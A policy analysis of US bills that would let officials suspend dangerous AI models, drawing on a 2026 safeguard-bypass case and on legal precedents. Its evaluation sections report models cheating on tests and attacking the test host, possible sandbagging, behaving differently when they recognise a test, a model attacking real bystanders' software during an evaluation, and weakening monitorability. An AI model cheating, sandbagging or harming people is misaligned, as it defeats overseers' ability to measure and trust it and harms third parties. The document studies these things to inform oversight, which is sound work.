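The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and his co-authors think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reported that Schiff had argued in October that companies could not police themselves, because of the profit motive and because careful companies risk falling behind. The MONITOR Act would put the burden of persuasion on the developer, whereas the FRONTIER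 Act would put it on the Secretary. A licensing law would still need a quick way to suspend a model that the regulator has already approved.

The SAFE AI Act comes from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. Jacobs described its power as "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). If the final wording follows that description, the trigger would be stricter than the FRONTIER Act's about how imminent the danger must be, but possibly looser about its scale. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. Those evaluators could check a reported fault without waiting for the developer's account. Most of the draft's measures would take effect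 18 months after passage, so a law passed in January 2027 would not be fully in force until mid-2028.

| Bill | Who could act | Condition | Time limit | Effect on export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then 90; renewable on a fresh finding | Bars their use on that ground |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident that has already occurred | None | None |
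| MONITOR Act | New Commerce Department regulator | No release without approval | A refusal holds until approval | None, unless the bill expressly limits them |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | New Commerce Department regulator | "Serious and immediate danger", in a sponsor's words | None in the sponsors' announcement | None, unless the bill expressly limits them |

### Where the bills stand after the elections

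Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill that has not passed by the time the new Congress meets in January lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

The FRONTIER Act was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in the autumn. In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill might reach the floor in December (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Most debate about the bill has concerned state laws. The July text would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as incident reporting. An earlier draft would have limited state law much more widely. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed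 but thought these limits made it harmful overall.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would let states keep stricter laws and would retain a power to block dangerous models. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full text had not appeared ten days later, so lawyers can still analyse only the July wording in detail. Developers will care much more about whether the 45-day limit and the exclusivity clause survive in their present form than about the summary's headline change.

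The AI Kill Switch Act is in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. Some Republicans support the idea, though not necessarily his text. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of Energy and Commerce, said he favours a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). The MONITOR Act is only days old, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft.

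President Trump is the main obstacle to enacting the bills. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he prefers "self-policing" and that in September he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of the leading AI companies. To override a veto, Democrats would need all of their own members plus about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan legislation but calls its scope and timing uncertain. An emergency power may be easier to agree on than most of the other provisions, since Trump's administration has already suspended a model, though his officials might resist a law that required them to give reasons for a suspension.

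Some Democrats think these powers are too weak. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting the government block models that fail independent safety tests. Representative Greg Casar replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A temporary suspension would not satisfy him, because the model could be released again.

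### The June 2026 order under each bill

Suppose each bill had been in force, with its regulator operating, when officials learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards.

The AI Kill Switch Act would not have allowed a suspension. People had tricked the model, and it had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything or pursued a goal of its own. No one had died or lost $100 million. The researchers' work might also count as structured testing, and Fable 5, released three days earlier, had no revenue in 2025. The bill would not change export law, so the Commerce Department could still have sent Anthropic the same letter.

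The FRONTIER Act would have given Secretary Lutnick a plausible route to acting against Fable 5. David Sacks's claim that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable fits one of the bill's three categories. The bill's requirement on scale would have been harder to meet. Lutnick would have needed grounds to think that Fable 5 might contribute materially to more than $1 billion in damage, or to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, in one incident. The publicly known evidence, some minor flaws and one working exploit, falls well short of that, though officials may have had more.

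The bill's definitions would have complicated Anthropic's best argument, that other models could do the same. The weapons category covers only help that is "not publicly available", which favours Anthropic because anyone could use the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. But a separate exclusion for publicly accessible information counts only sources other than foundation models, the bill's term for general-purpose models. The government would say that Congress meant to stop developers from pointing to their rivals, though either reading is defensible.

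None of this would have prevented a provisional order on 12 June. Lutnick would have needed only a preliminary determination, and no court could have reviewed it on ordinary grounds. The order could have run until 27 July, almost four weeks longer than the actual controls. Even if Anthropic had requested a hearing at once, the ruling would not have been due until 12 July, when Fable 5 was already back. Section 8 would therefore have given Anthropic little advantage in speed over negotiating.

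The bill would have required Lutnick to state in the order his preliminary basis, what Anthropic needed to fix and when he would lift the restrictions. Congress would have had a copy by 15 June, three days before four House members wrote to ask for the reasons. Lutnick could also have barred Fable 5 only until it had a filter against the reported technique and left Mythos 5 available to its vetted partners, without restricting anyone by nationality.

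It is less certain whether he could have used export controls instead. The regulation he cited concerns foreign military intelligence, and he could have said that this concern was his real reason. Anthropic would have cited Sacks's remarks about a cyber weapon as evidence that fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the decision. If a judge had agreed, the letter would have been unenforceable. If the government had replied that the danger was never catastrophic, it might have kept its export controls, but it would have had to admit that the bypass was less serious than officials had suggested.

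Under the MONITOR Act, Anthropic would have needed approval before 9 June. The regulator would quite likely have granted it, because testers had found no universal bypass before the launch. Three days later, the regulator would have faced the same decision about a model it had just approved. It might have hesitated to admit a mistake, or overreacted to avoid blame for one.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the argument would have been about whether the danger was "immediate", because officials had a working bypass but disclosed no attack in progress. Evaluators already inside Anthropic could have repeated the Amazon researchers' tests that afternoon and told the regulator how much further the technique went. The two sides were still disputing this when the models became available again.

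## What evidence should justify a suspension, and who should advise?

Of the bills before Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act requires an incident before an official can stop a model, while the FRONTIER Act requires only an "impending" danger. An official who must wait for firmer evidence will suspend fewer harmless models but stop more dangerous ones too late.

### Five triggers and the errors they invite

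Harm that has already occurred is the easiest trigger to prove. It suits losses that accumulate, such as those of binary options buyers, because a suspension order made after the first losses still protects people who have not yet been harmed. It comes too late to prevent a single catastrophe. It can also be slow, since someone has to trace the harm to a model and report it. The *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) proposed in June, would give developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

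An authority that acts on tests showing a dangerous capability can suspend a model before anyone is hurt. The usual error with this kind of evidence is to suspend a model that does more good than harm, because the same capability can often be used for either. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Attackers could exploit such flaws, but finding them also lets defenders fix them. A fixed capability threshold also goes out of date quickly, and might cover every leading model within a year or so.

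A failed safeguard, the trigger in June 2026, is more specific, and the developer can usually tell from it what to repair. But people find ways around almost every safeguard, so this trigger could justify suspending almost any model. The Atlantic Council analysis of the Fable 5 shutdown therefore calls for the government to publish a severity threshold that separates a patchable bug from a national emergency. Without a published threshold, developers would also have a reason to stop inviting outsiders to look for faults.

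A breach of duty triggers the European Commission's interim orders. Lawyers can check whether a breach occurred, but breaches are only loosely related to danger. A careful company may file a report late, and a company that has met every requirement may still release a dangerous model. Breach is a better ground for suspension when the safety evaluation itself is missing, because then nobody outside the company knows how dangerous the model is.

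A credible forecast of harm allows the earliest action but is the hardest evidence to disprove. If no attack follows, officials can say the suspension prevented one. This makes forecasts attractive to an official who dislikes a company for other reasons. But for irreversible harm, such as the release of an engineered virus, a rule that excluded forecasts would prevent officials from acting in time. The law could at least require a forecast to state who is expected to do what with the model, and by when.

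These triggers work better together because each makes up for a weakness in the others. The hypothetical order against Larch 4 combined a measured capability, a failed safeguard and a forecast of harm.

### What a suspension must achieve to be worth its cost

Suppose a full suspension of Larch 4 would cost its users and developer a total of $20 million a day. A 45-day order, the longest provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, would then cost $900 million. By the rough rule for suspensions, the order breaks even if it cuts the chance of a $1 billion harm by 900 ÷ 1,000, or 90 percentage points. For a $50 billion harm, the break-even reduction is 900 ÷ 50,000, or 1.8 percentage points.

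Suppose also that Larch Systems could disable only the functions that help with hacking, at a tenth of the daily cost.

| Order | Cost | Break-even cut in the chance of a $1 billion harm | Break-even cut in the chance of a $50 billion harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, 45 days | $900 million | 90 points | 1.8 points |
| Full, 10 days | $200 million | 20 points | 0.4 points |
| Hacking functions only, 45 days | $90 million | 9 points | 0.18 points |
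| Hacking functions only, 10 days | $20 million | 2 points | 0.04 points |

The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold for property damage at $1 billion. Given these costs of suspension, a full 45-day order over a harm of that size is worth it only if the harm was almost certain and the order was almost certain to prevent it. Each order therefore needs its own judgement, even when the harm meets the legal threshold.

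The shorter order is worth its cost only if ten days are enough to repair the fault. Otherwise the attack may come on day eleven, and the order will have achieved almost nothing. The narrower order may also prevent less harm. Suppose it removes 60% of the risk and a full suspension removes all of it. If the chance of the $50 billion harm is 3%, the full 45-day order has a net benefit of $600 million ($1,500 million − $900 million) and the narrow one $810 million ($900 million − $90 million). At 5%, the full order has the larger net benefit, $1.6 billion compared with $1.41 billion. The two are equal at about 4%.

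No existing test can determine whether the chance is 3% or 5%, so the calculation is more useful for identifying which facts matter and for ruling out long, broad suspension orders against moderate harms.

This calculation also leaves out a good deal. If defenders lose a tool and the chance of another $50 billion attack rises by half a percentage point, the full 45-day order must cut the original risk by 2.3 points instead of 1.8 to be justified. Attackers may also switch to another model. If 70% of the risk would move to rivals, the suspension removes only 30% of it, so the chance of the harm before the suspension must be at least 6% to justify the order. For the $1 billion harm, no probability would then be high enough.

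### How much can a test prove?

The best recent measurement of a dangerous capability comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). It built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, and gave AI models the goal of taking control of the research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing.

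This would be strong evidence for a capability trigger but much weaker evidence that the public is in danger. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security staff, one important Windows defence was off, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But a larger budget or a skilled person guiding the model might produce more damaging attacks, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

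Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. AISI found that every model it tested for this tried to cheat. In hacking exercises, The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Some models searched the internet for the answer, and others attacked the system that hosted the test. A model that breaks into the testing system has also shown some capability, but an authority should still have someone read the record of a successful run before relying on the score.

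Errors that understate a model's dangerous abilities are harder to detect. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes the company's warning that models could "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, in tests of these abilities. They might do so on their own or because a person told them to. A developer worried about a suspension could in principle tell its model to sandbag, which is a reason to give government testers their own access to the model.

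### Models that recognise the test

Tests of behaviour can also mislead because a model may act differently when it recognises a test. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. The model didn't necessarily act on that possibility. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

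OpenAI researchers found that six models did 10 to 37 percentage points worse at respecting warnings in a test than in similar real programming work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). This is the reverse of the obvious fear, that models behave well only while someone is testing them. The models' reasoning mentioned being tested in 57–84% of test cases, against 5–24% of real ones.

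This seems to be because many models misjudged the test's purpose. Models that worked out that the test was about heeding warnings succeeded 61% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material, they tended to ignore the warnings and succeeded only 23% of the time. The test cases only roughly matched real ones, and the sample was only six models. Still, an authority that relied on the test scores alone would have overestimated how often these models misbehave in use.

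OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. Tests of behaviour may therefore rank models fairly well even when they give the wrong rate of misbehaviour. A ranking helps officials choose which model to investigate, but it is less useful for deciding whether to suspend a model, because that depends on how often that model will do harm.

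An incident in July 2026 suggests that a regulator should not discount bad behaviour even if the model thought the setting was fake. During an AISI hacking evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise, by tampering with software that they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

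A bad test result that independent testers can reproduce should carry a lot of weight, while a clean result should carry little. This favours provisional orders, which rest on bad results, but makes it harder to decide when to lift them. Monitoring a model in real use could supply some of the missing evidence, but monitoring is also becoming less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

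### Danger that other models already pose

Even a sound test of one model doesn't show what suspending it would achieve. Anthropic argued in June that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws as Fable 5, as Rozenshtein noted. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models.

To check such an argument, testers could give several models the same task, tools and budget, and compare the results. They would have to decide which rivals to include. A model with open weights is a fair comparison because nobody can recall it, but a hosted rival is a poor one if the testers have removed its working filters. Testers also need to compare time and cost as well as success rates. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke into AISI's network every time, so a pass-or-fail comparison would show no difference between them. But the newer model took about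 a third of the time and cost $168 rather than $429, which would matter to a criminal planning a hundred attacks.

Judging each model only by the risk it adds is a problem when several models are equally dangerous. If five companies release such models, each can truthfully say that suspending its own would make little difference. An authority that accepts this argument from all of them can never act, while one that rejects it may punish a single company without reducing the risk. The authority should therefore compare possible orders as well as models. If a bypass works on all five models, it should consider restricting the affected function for every developer, which would be less disruptive than fully suspending one model and would leave attackers fewer alternatives. The restriction would still not reach open weights already in circulation.

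### Government testers and their limits

CAISI, the AI testing body within the US Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, has no power to restrict a model. It gets access to models through voluntary agreements, including those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Executive Gov reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. CAISI can test in classified settings and draw on experts from other agencies.

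CAISI is well placed to check a reported bypass quickly, because it may already have the model and staff who know it. It can also review classified intelligence about who might exploit the fault. But a company can't easily answer a finding based on evidence it isn't allowed to see, so such a finding should at least come with a description of the fault that engineers can use.

But the agency is fragile. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a bill that would raise its funding to at most $20 million, the cost of one day of the invented suspension, and notes that no law defines its responsibilities. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, leaving NIST's director temporarily in charge (The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*). A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) provides for a study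 of whether CAISI should become a separate agency and what further powers it needs.

CAISI is independent of the companies it tests but not of the Commerce Secretary. It also has to recruit from those companies, because few other people have the skills. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of an OpenAI plan, recommends recusal rules and cooling-off periods for such staff.

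### Private verifiers, panels and the developer

Licensed private verifiers, which the FRONTIER Act would use, could hire more freely and pay more. Their weakness, as in financial auditing, is that the company under review chooses and pays the reviewer. Anthropic's framework calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. A common industry fund could pay the evaluators. Khan doubts that the United States needs a private verification industry. Such schemes make sense when the government has too many assessments to do itself, but there are only about five frontier developers, and hardly any qualified assessors exist yet.

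Private firms would still be useful for routine reviews and as a check on a government tester under political pressure. They are less suited to an emergency, because a firm contracted for a yearly review may have neither current access to the model nor clearance to see the intelligence behind a warning.

A standing scientific panel is probably the most independent adviser, since its members can come from several countries and don't depend on one department for promotion. It tends to be slower, and the EU's AI panel, for example, can issue an alert only by majority vote. But the EU's medicines committee reported on the AstraZeneca vaccine within a week of Denmark pausing its use. A panel must also rely on other people's tests unless the law gives it its own access to models. It would be most useful a few days into a suspension, when there are results to review and the authority has to decide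 whether to continue.

No outside adviser has as much access as the developer. The developer may be the only one with logs that show whether anyone has used a bypass outside testing, and its engineers know how long a repair will take. But it has the strongest reason to play down the danger, and Anthropic's first statement in June left out the working exploit. The authority should hear from the developer immediately and demand its logs, but someone else should run the decisive test.

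### The Atlantic Council's separation of review and enforcement

The Atlantic Council analysis proposes that CAISI carry out safety reviews and that BIS, which imposed the June controls, enforce restrictions only after CAISI issues a written finding. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would supply threat data. The criteria for restricting a model, including the capabilities that trigger a review, would be public. Congress would receive each emergency finding within 48 hours, and the emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it based on new evidence.

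In June this would have forced the government to settle whether CAISI agreed with BIS, and either answer would have been better than a letter without reasons. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers praised Fable 5's safeguards. If they had put that in writing on 12 June, BIS could not have acted. If they had instead found a serious gap, Anthropic would have known what to repair.

The separation between CAISI and BIS is weaker than it looks, because both belong to the Commerce Department. A Secretary who wants a suspension can pressure the people who must write the finding. Congress could reduce this risk by giving CAISI's director a fixed term and requiring the department to preserve any dissenting technical advice.

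The proposal also requires a finding from CAISI before any order, so a dangerous model could be left running because CAISI has too few testers. The finding must show "broad, ongoing harm", a standard so high that it would have ruled out the June order, since officials disclosed no attack. It would also rule out an order against a model shown to give working instructions for a biological weapon, until somebody used them. This wording would therefore stop the government from acting against a genuine threat, despite the analysis's claim that its rules would not. Adding "or imminent" after "ongoing" would solve most of the problem.

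The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if it could lead to a suspension. It therefore recommends that the thresholds for a review not depend on what firms volunteer. This is right but insufficient, because CAISI's access to models is itself voluntary. Congress would have to give CAISI a legal right to test models before the division of labour could work when a company refuses to cooperate.

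### Amodei's case for a power to block

Two days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argued for a stronger government role in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared frontier models to aircraft and said the government should be able to block or reverse a release that fails high safety standards. Independent testing would be mandatory and cover four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency or a licensed private body could run the tests.

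He argues for acting now because the risks have become concrete. Regulation written in 2023 might have aimed at the wrong dangers, he says, but Mythos Preview has since shown what a model can do to software security. This argument is convincing for hacking, where testers can watch a model break into a network, but less convincing for loss of control and automated research. Khan, discussing OpenAI's similar list, points out that there is no agreed way to measure either. A third-party assessment of those risks would be mostly expert judgement, and two honest evaluators might disagree.

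Anthropic's framework offers several ways to limit the power. One option would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk and require it to find one of four violations: missing reports or evaluations, an unsuitable evaluator, too little time or access for the evaluator, or an assessment that the model poses a significant catastrophic risk despite its safeguards. Another would require the agency to sue for a remedy, although in an imminent emergency it could impose one provisionally, subject to a court's approval within a set period. Developers with equally capable models would face the same standards, which would have made it harder to single out Anthropic.

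These limits would protect companies well, but they suit scheduled reviews better than faults discovered unexpectedly. When the Amazon researchers reported their bypass, no independent evaluator had assessed it. Amazon could not have filled that role because it is an investor, and the framework excludes anyone with a financial interest in the developer. Yet an investor's warning is arguably more credible than most, since the investor has money to lose. If Congress had adopted the ban on the agency's own assessments, officials would have had to find an evaluator before acting, however strong their own evidence.

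Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would lock in its dominance. Mandatory testing costs a new competitor proportionately more. But the framework exempts developers that earn no more than $500 million a year from AI and spend no more than $1 billion on research, and the suspension power would apply to Anthropic's own products. Anthropic's commercial interest is more a reason to examine the limits on the agency closely than to reject the power.

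OpenAI's plan, published the same month, would also require a government evaluation before release, but CAISI could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Khan objects that this would bind companies least when the evaluator is busiest, and suggests a limited extension of the deadline instead. Amodei's version at least gives the evaluation a consequence, but it needs an exception for emergencies. The agency should be able to act for a few days on a fault that government testers have reproduced themselves, while an outside evaluator checks their work.

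## How long should a suspension last, and who can overturn it?

An outside evaluator may need only a few days to check a reported bypass, but the developer may need weeks to fix it. A suspension law therefore has to specify what happens when the first order expires. It can set an expiry date for each order, limit how often officials may renew one, and end the power itself on a set date unless legislators vote to keep it.

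An expiry date prevents an order from continuing just because nobody has looked at it again, but officials can defeat it by renewing the order on the same facts. A limit on renewals prevents a temporary order from becoming a permanent ban without the fuller procedure such a ban requires. Officials may be able to restart the count, however, by withdrawing the order and issuing a nearly identical one. A sunset clause on the suspension power itself makes legislators reconsider the power as the technology changes, unless officials can find another law that lets them suspend releases.

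Officials can also avoid all of these limits by lifting an order early in return for promises from the company. That leaves no order to expire or for a court to review, but the company must still keep its promises or risk another suspension. Anthropic's undisclosed commitments of June 2026 had this effect.

A strict limit on renewals has its own risk, because a model may still be faulty when the last renewal ends. Making each extension harder to obtain is probably better than forbidding extensions. For example, an official might be able to suspend a release alone for a few days, but need the agreement of an expert panel for a few weeks and of a judge for anything longer.

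### Do expiry dates bind?

The longest test of expiry dates on emergency measures is the US National Emergencies Act of 1976. A president who declares a national emergency gains special powers under other laws, and the emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. The United States has been in a continuous state of emergency since November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis (Little, 2025). Congress had passed the Act to prevent this, after a Senate committee found four outdated emergencies still in force, including one Franklin Roosevelt had declared over the banks in 1933 (Little, 2025).

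The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists every emergency declared under the Act. Of the first 89, declared through July 2025, President Trump renewed 44 between July 2025 and June 2026, including 24 that were more than ten years old. Only about five of the 89 seem to have lapsed because no president renewed them, and one of those had been replaced by a new declaration. Congress ended only one, the Covid-19 emergency. *National Emergencies, and More from CRS* (Aftergood, 2019) reports a Congressional Research Service count of 30 emergencies in force in February 2019. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives a later count of 48.

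The yearly expiry has so little effect because the person who declared the emergency also decides whether to renew it, and hardly has to give a reason. The 2024 notice renewing the emergency of September 2001, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*, explains that "the terrorist threat continues". *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) reports that Trump extended his energy emergency in January 2026 without further explanation.

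Congress was supposed to be the main check. It could originally end an emergency by a vote of both houses, but in 1983 the Supreme Court held that such votes need the president's signature. Ending an emergency over a president's veto therefore takes a two-thirds majority in both houses. In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and Congress failed to override him.

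AI suspensions would probably be harder to renew indefinitely. Many of these emergencies support sanctions on foreigners who have little influence in Washington, whereas a suspended developer's lawyers and customers would contest every extension.

Expiry dates seem to work somewhat better when a legislature has to vote to renew powers. In the Patriot Act of 2001, Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions an end date of December 2005. It later made 14 of them permanent, which suggests most temporary powers survive. But the other two kept their end dates, which gave critics some leverage. In 2015 Congress let them lapse briefly and restored them only after ending the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. They lapsed again in March 2020.

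A sunset on a whole power can also fail, as it did in export control law. Congress repeatedly let the old export control statute expire, and presidents kept its regulations in force by declaring emergencies. The Brennan Center lists six declarations titled "Continuation of Export Control Regulations". The latest dates from August 2001, and Trump renewed it in August 2025, seven years after Congress had given the regulations a permanent basis. The Commerce Department used the same regulations against Anthropic.

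*Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, by the watchdog group POGO, proposes that emergencies end after 30 days unless Congress votes to extend them, with a further vote each year. Extending the suspension of an AI model should likewise require agreement from someone other than whoever imposed it. A court or an independent panel would be better than Congress for decisions about a single model, because if Congress decided, a company's return to the market could depend on which party it had offended.

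### When should a judge become involved?

Under US workplace safety law, officials need a judge's approval before they can close a dangerous site, and an order issued without hearing the employer lasts at most five days. Officials therefore can't close a site out of spite, but workers stay in danger until a judge acts. If the Secretary of Labor arbitrarily refuses to seek an order, the workers can sue to force the Secretary to seek one. The bills on AI suspensions don't offer this remedy to people endangered by a model.

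Aviation regulators can order a suspension before a judge reviews it. Perez finds similar powers in almost every regulated field. But the company has to bring the case, and the suspension may end before a court decides it. American law reduces this problem for emergency action against an individual pilot's or airline's certificate. The holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board to review whether there really is an emergency, and the board has five days to answer. It then has to decide the full appeal within 60 days.

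Section 303 of the Clean Air Act combines the two approaches. Before issuing its own 60-day order, the Environmental Protection Agency must try to confirm its information with state and local authorities. If the agency sues within those 60 days, the order continues for another 14 days, or longer if the court agrees. The polluter spends at most 74 days under an order that no judge has approved. In May 2021 the agency used this power to halt an oil refinery in the US Virgin Islands that had sprayed oil over nearby homes. The government sued just before the 60 days ran out.

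This is probably the best approach for AI, because the agency can act within hours but has to start the court case itself. Sixty days is too long for a hosted model, though. Anthropic had a new classifier within 18 days, so a limit of two or three weeks would bring in a judge while the decision still mattered.

The US Constitution normally requires the government to offer a hearing before it takes away someone's property. Courts allow a later hearing when waiting would be dangerous. They weigh the owner's loss, the risk of a mistake, how far an earlier hearing would reduce that risk, and the public's need for speed. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close dangerous surface mines immediately, partly because the operators could quickly get a hearing afterwards.

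The later hearing has to be prompt. In 1979 the Court considered the 15-day suspension of a racehorse trainer whose horse had tested positive for a drug. It held that New York could suspend him before a hearing, but had violated the Constitution by not guaranteeing a prompt one afterward, since he might have served the whole suspension before anyone ruled on it. A developer could cite this case against the FRONTIER Act, under which a ruling may take 30 of a provisional order's 45 days. The government would answer that the ruling at least has to come before the order expires.

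EU law instead requires a measure to be proportionate. The measure must be able to achieve its aim, it must be the least burdensome of the equally effective options, and its burden must not be excessive compared with its benefit. For an AI model, the dispute would mostly be about whether a less burdensome option would work as well. If a filter could block the dangerous requests, a full suspension would be hard to defend.

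EU judges give officials considerable discretion on technical questions. In 2002 they upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although the EU's own scientific committee had not thought the evidence justified one. The court held that officials could act before the danger was proven, but not on a purely hypothetical risk, and that they could depart from expert advice only for reasons of comparable scientific quality. An EU measure stays in force while a company challenges it, but the company can ask the court to suspend it if the case is urgent.

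### The deepwater drilling moratorium

The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers, and oil flowed from the well for almost three months. On 28 May, the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered a six-month suspension of drilling on new wells in more than 500 feet of water. The order stopped work on 33 wells and froze applications for new permits.

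Hornbeck Offshore, which supplies ships to deepwater rigs, sued with other companies on 7 June. On 22 June, Judge Martin Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the ban in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2010). He accepted that the government could suspend dangerous drilling, but found that Salazar had probably acted arbitrarily because he had not shown how his evidence justified so broad a ban. The safety report behind the ban discussed wells deeper than 1,000 feet and did not explain why 33 other wells were dangerous. Salazar also did not seem to have considered suspending individual rigs until they met the new safety rules.

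The handling of the expert advice made this worse. According to the report, seven experts had reviewed its recommendations, but five of them and three other advisers publicly disagreed with the blanket ban. The draft they had seen proposed a narrower ban. The department's inspector general later found that White House officials had inappropriately modified the report after the experts' review. An AI authority could avoid this by publishing its panel's advice in the panel's own words.

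The government did have arguments for a broad ban. In one set of tests, the shear rams, which cut the pipe and seal the well in a blowout, had failed on three of six rigs. The spill was also using up the government's resources, so the government might not have been able to handle a second spill, however careful the other companies were. Feldman found the first point unconnected to the 500-foot limit and called the second a disturbing admission. If Salazar had based his order on these arguments, it might well have survived. A fault shared by several AI models, or an attack that has already overwhelmed responders, could similarly justify an order covering many developers.

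The injunction changed very little. Salazar said on the day of the ruling that he would issue a new order, and officials told the industry the same six days later. No company was likely to restart an expensive rig just to drill for a few weeks. The government asked the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to put the injunction on hold, but the court refused because Salazar had not shown that any drilling was about to resume. Legal Planet's *Stay denied in appeal of offshore moratorium decision* (2010) objected that the judges had drawn the wrong conclusion, since the companies had needed to show irreparable harm to get the injunction.

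On 12 July Salazar withdrew the first ban and issued a second. It covered the same rigs and ended on the same date, 30 November, but it ran to 22 pages and defined its scope by type of safety equipment instead of depth. The government cited 618 new documents, but Feldman replied that most of the information in them had been available in May. In September Feldman, of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, refused to dismiss the case and warned that agencies could withdraw and reissue orders to manipulate the courts' jurisdiction. Later that month the Fifth Circuit dismissed the government's appeal in *Hornbeck v. Salazar* because the injunction was "legally and practically dead". It never ruled on whether either ban was lawful.

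Feldman later held the department in contempt and ordered it to pay about $530,000 in costs and legal fees. The appeals court reversed this decision 2–1. Judge Southwick (2013), in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*, explained that the injunction had blocked the May order for lack of explanation and did not prohibit a new order, even an identical one. He wrote that it would have been "a very different case" if Feldman had found that Salazar lacked the power to impose a ban. The dissenting judge feared that the decision would encourage creative ways around court orders. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2013 (SCOTUSblog, *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Jewell*).

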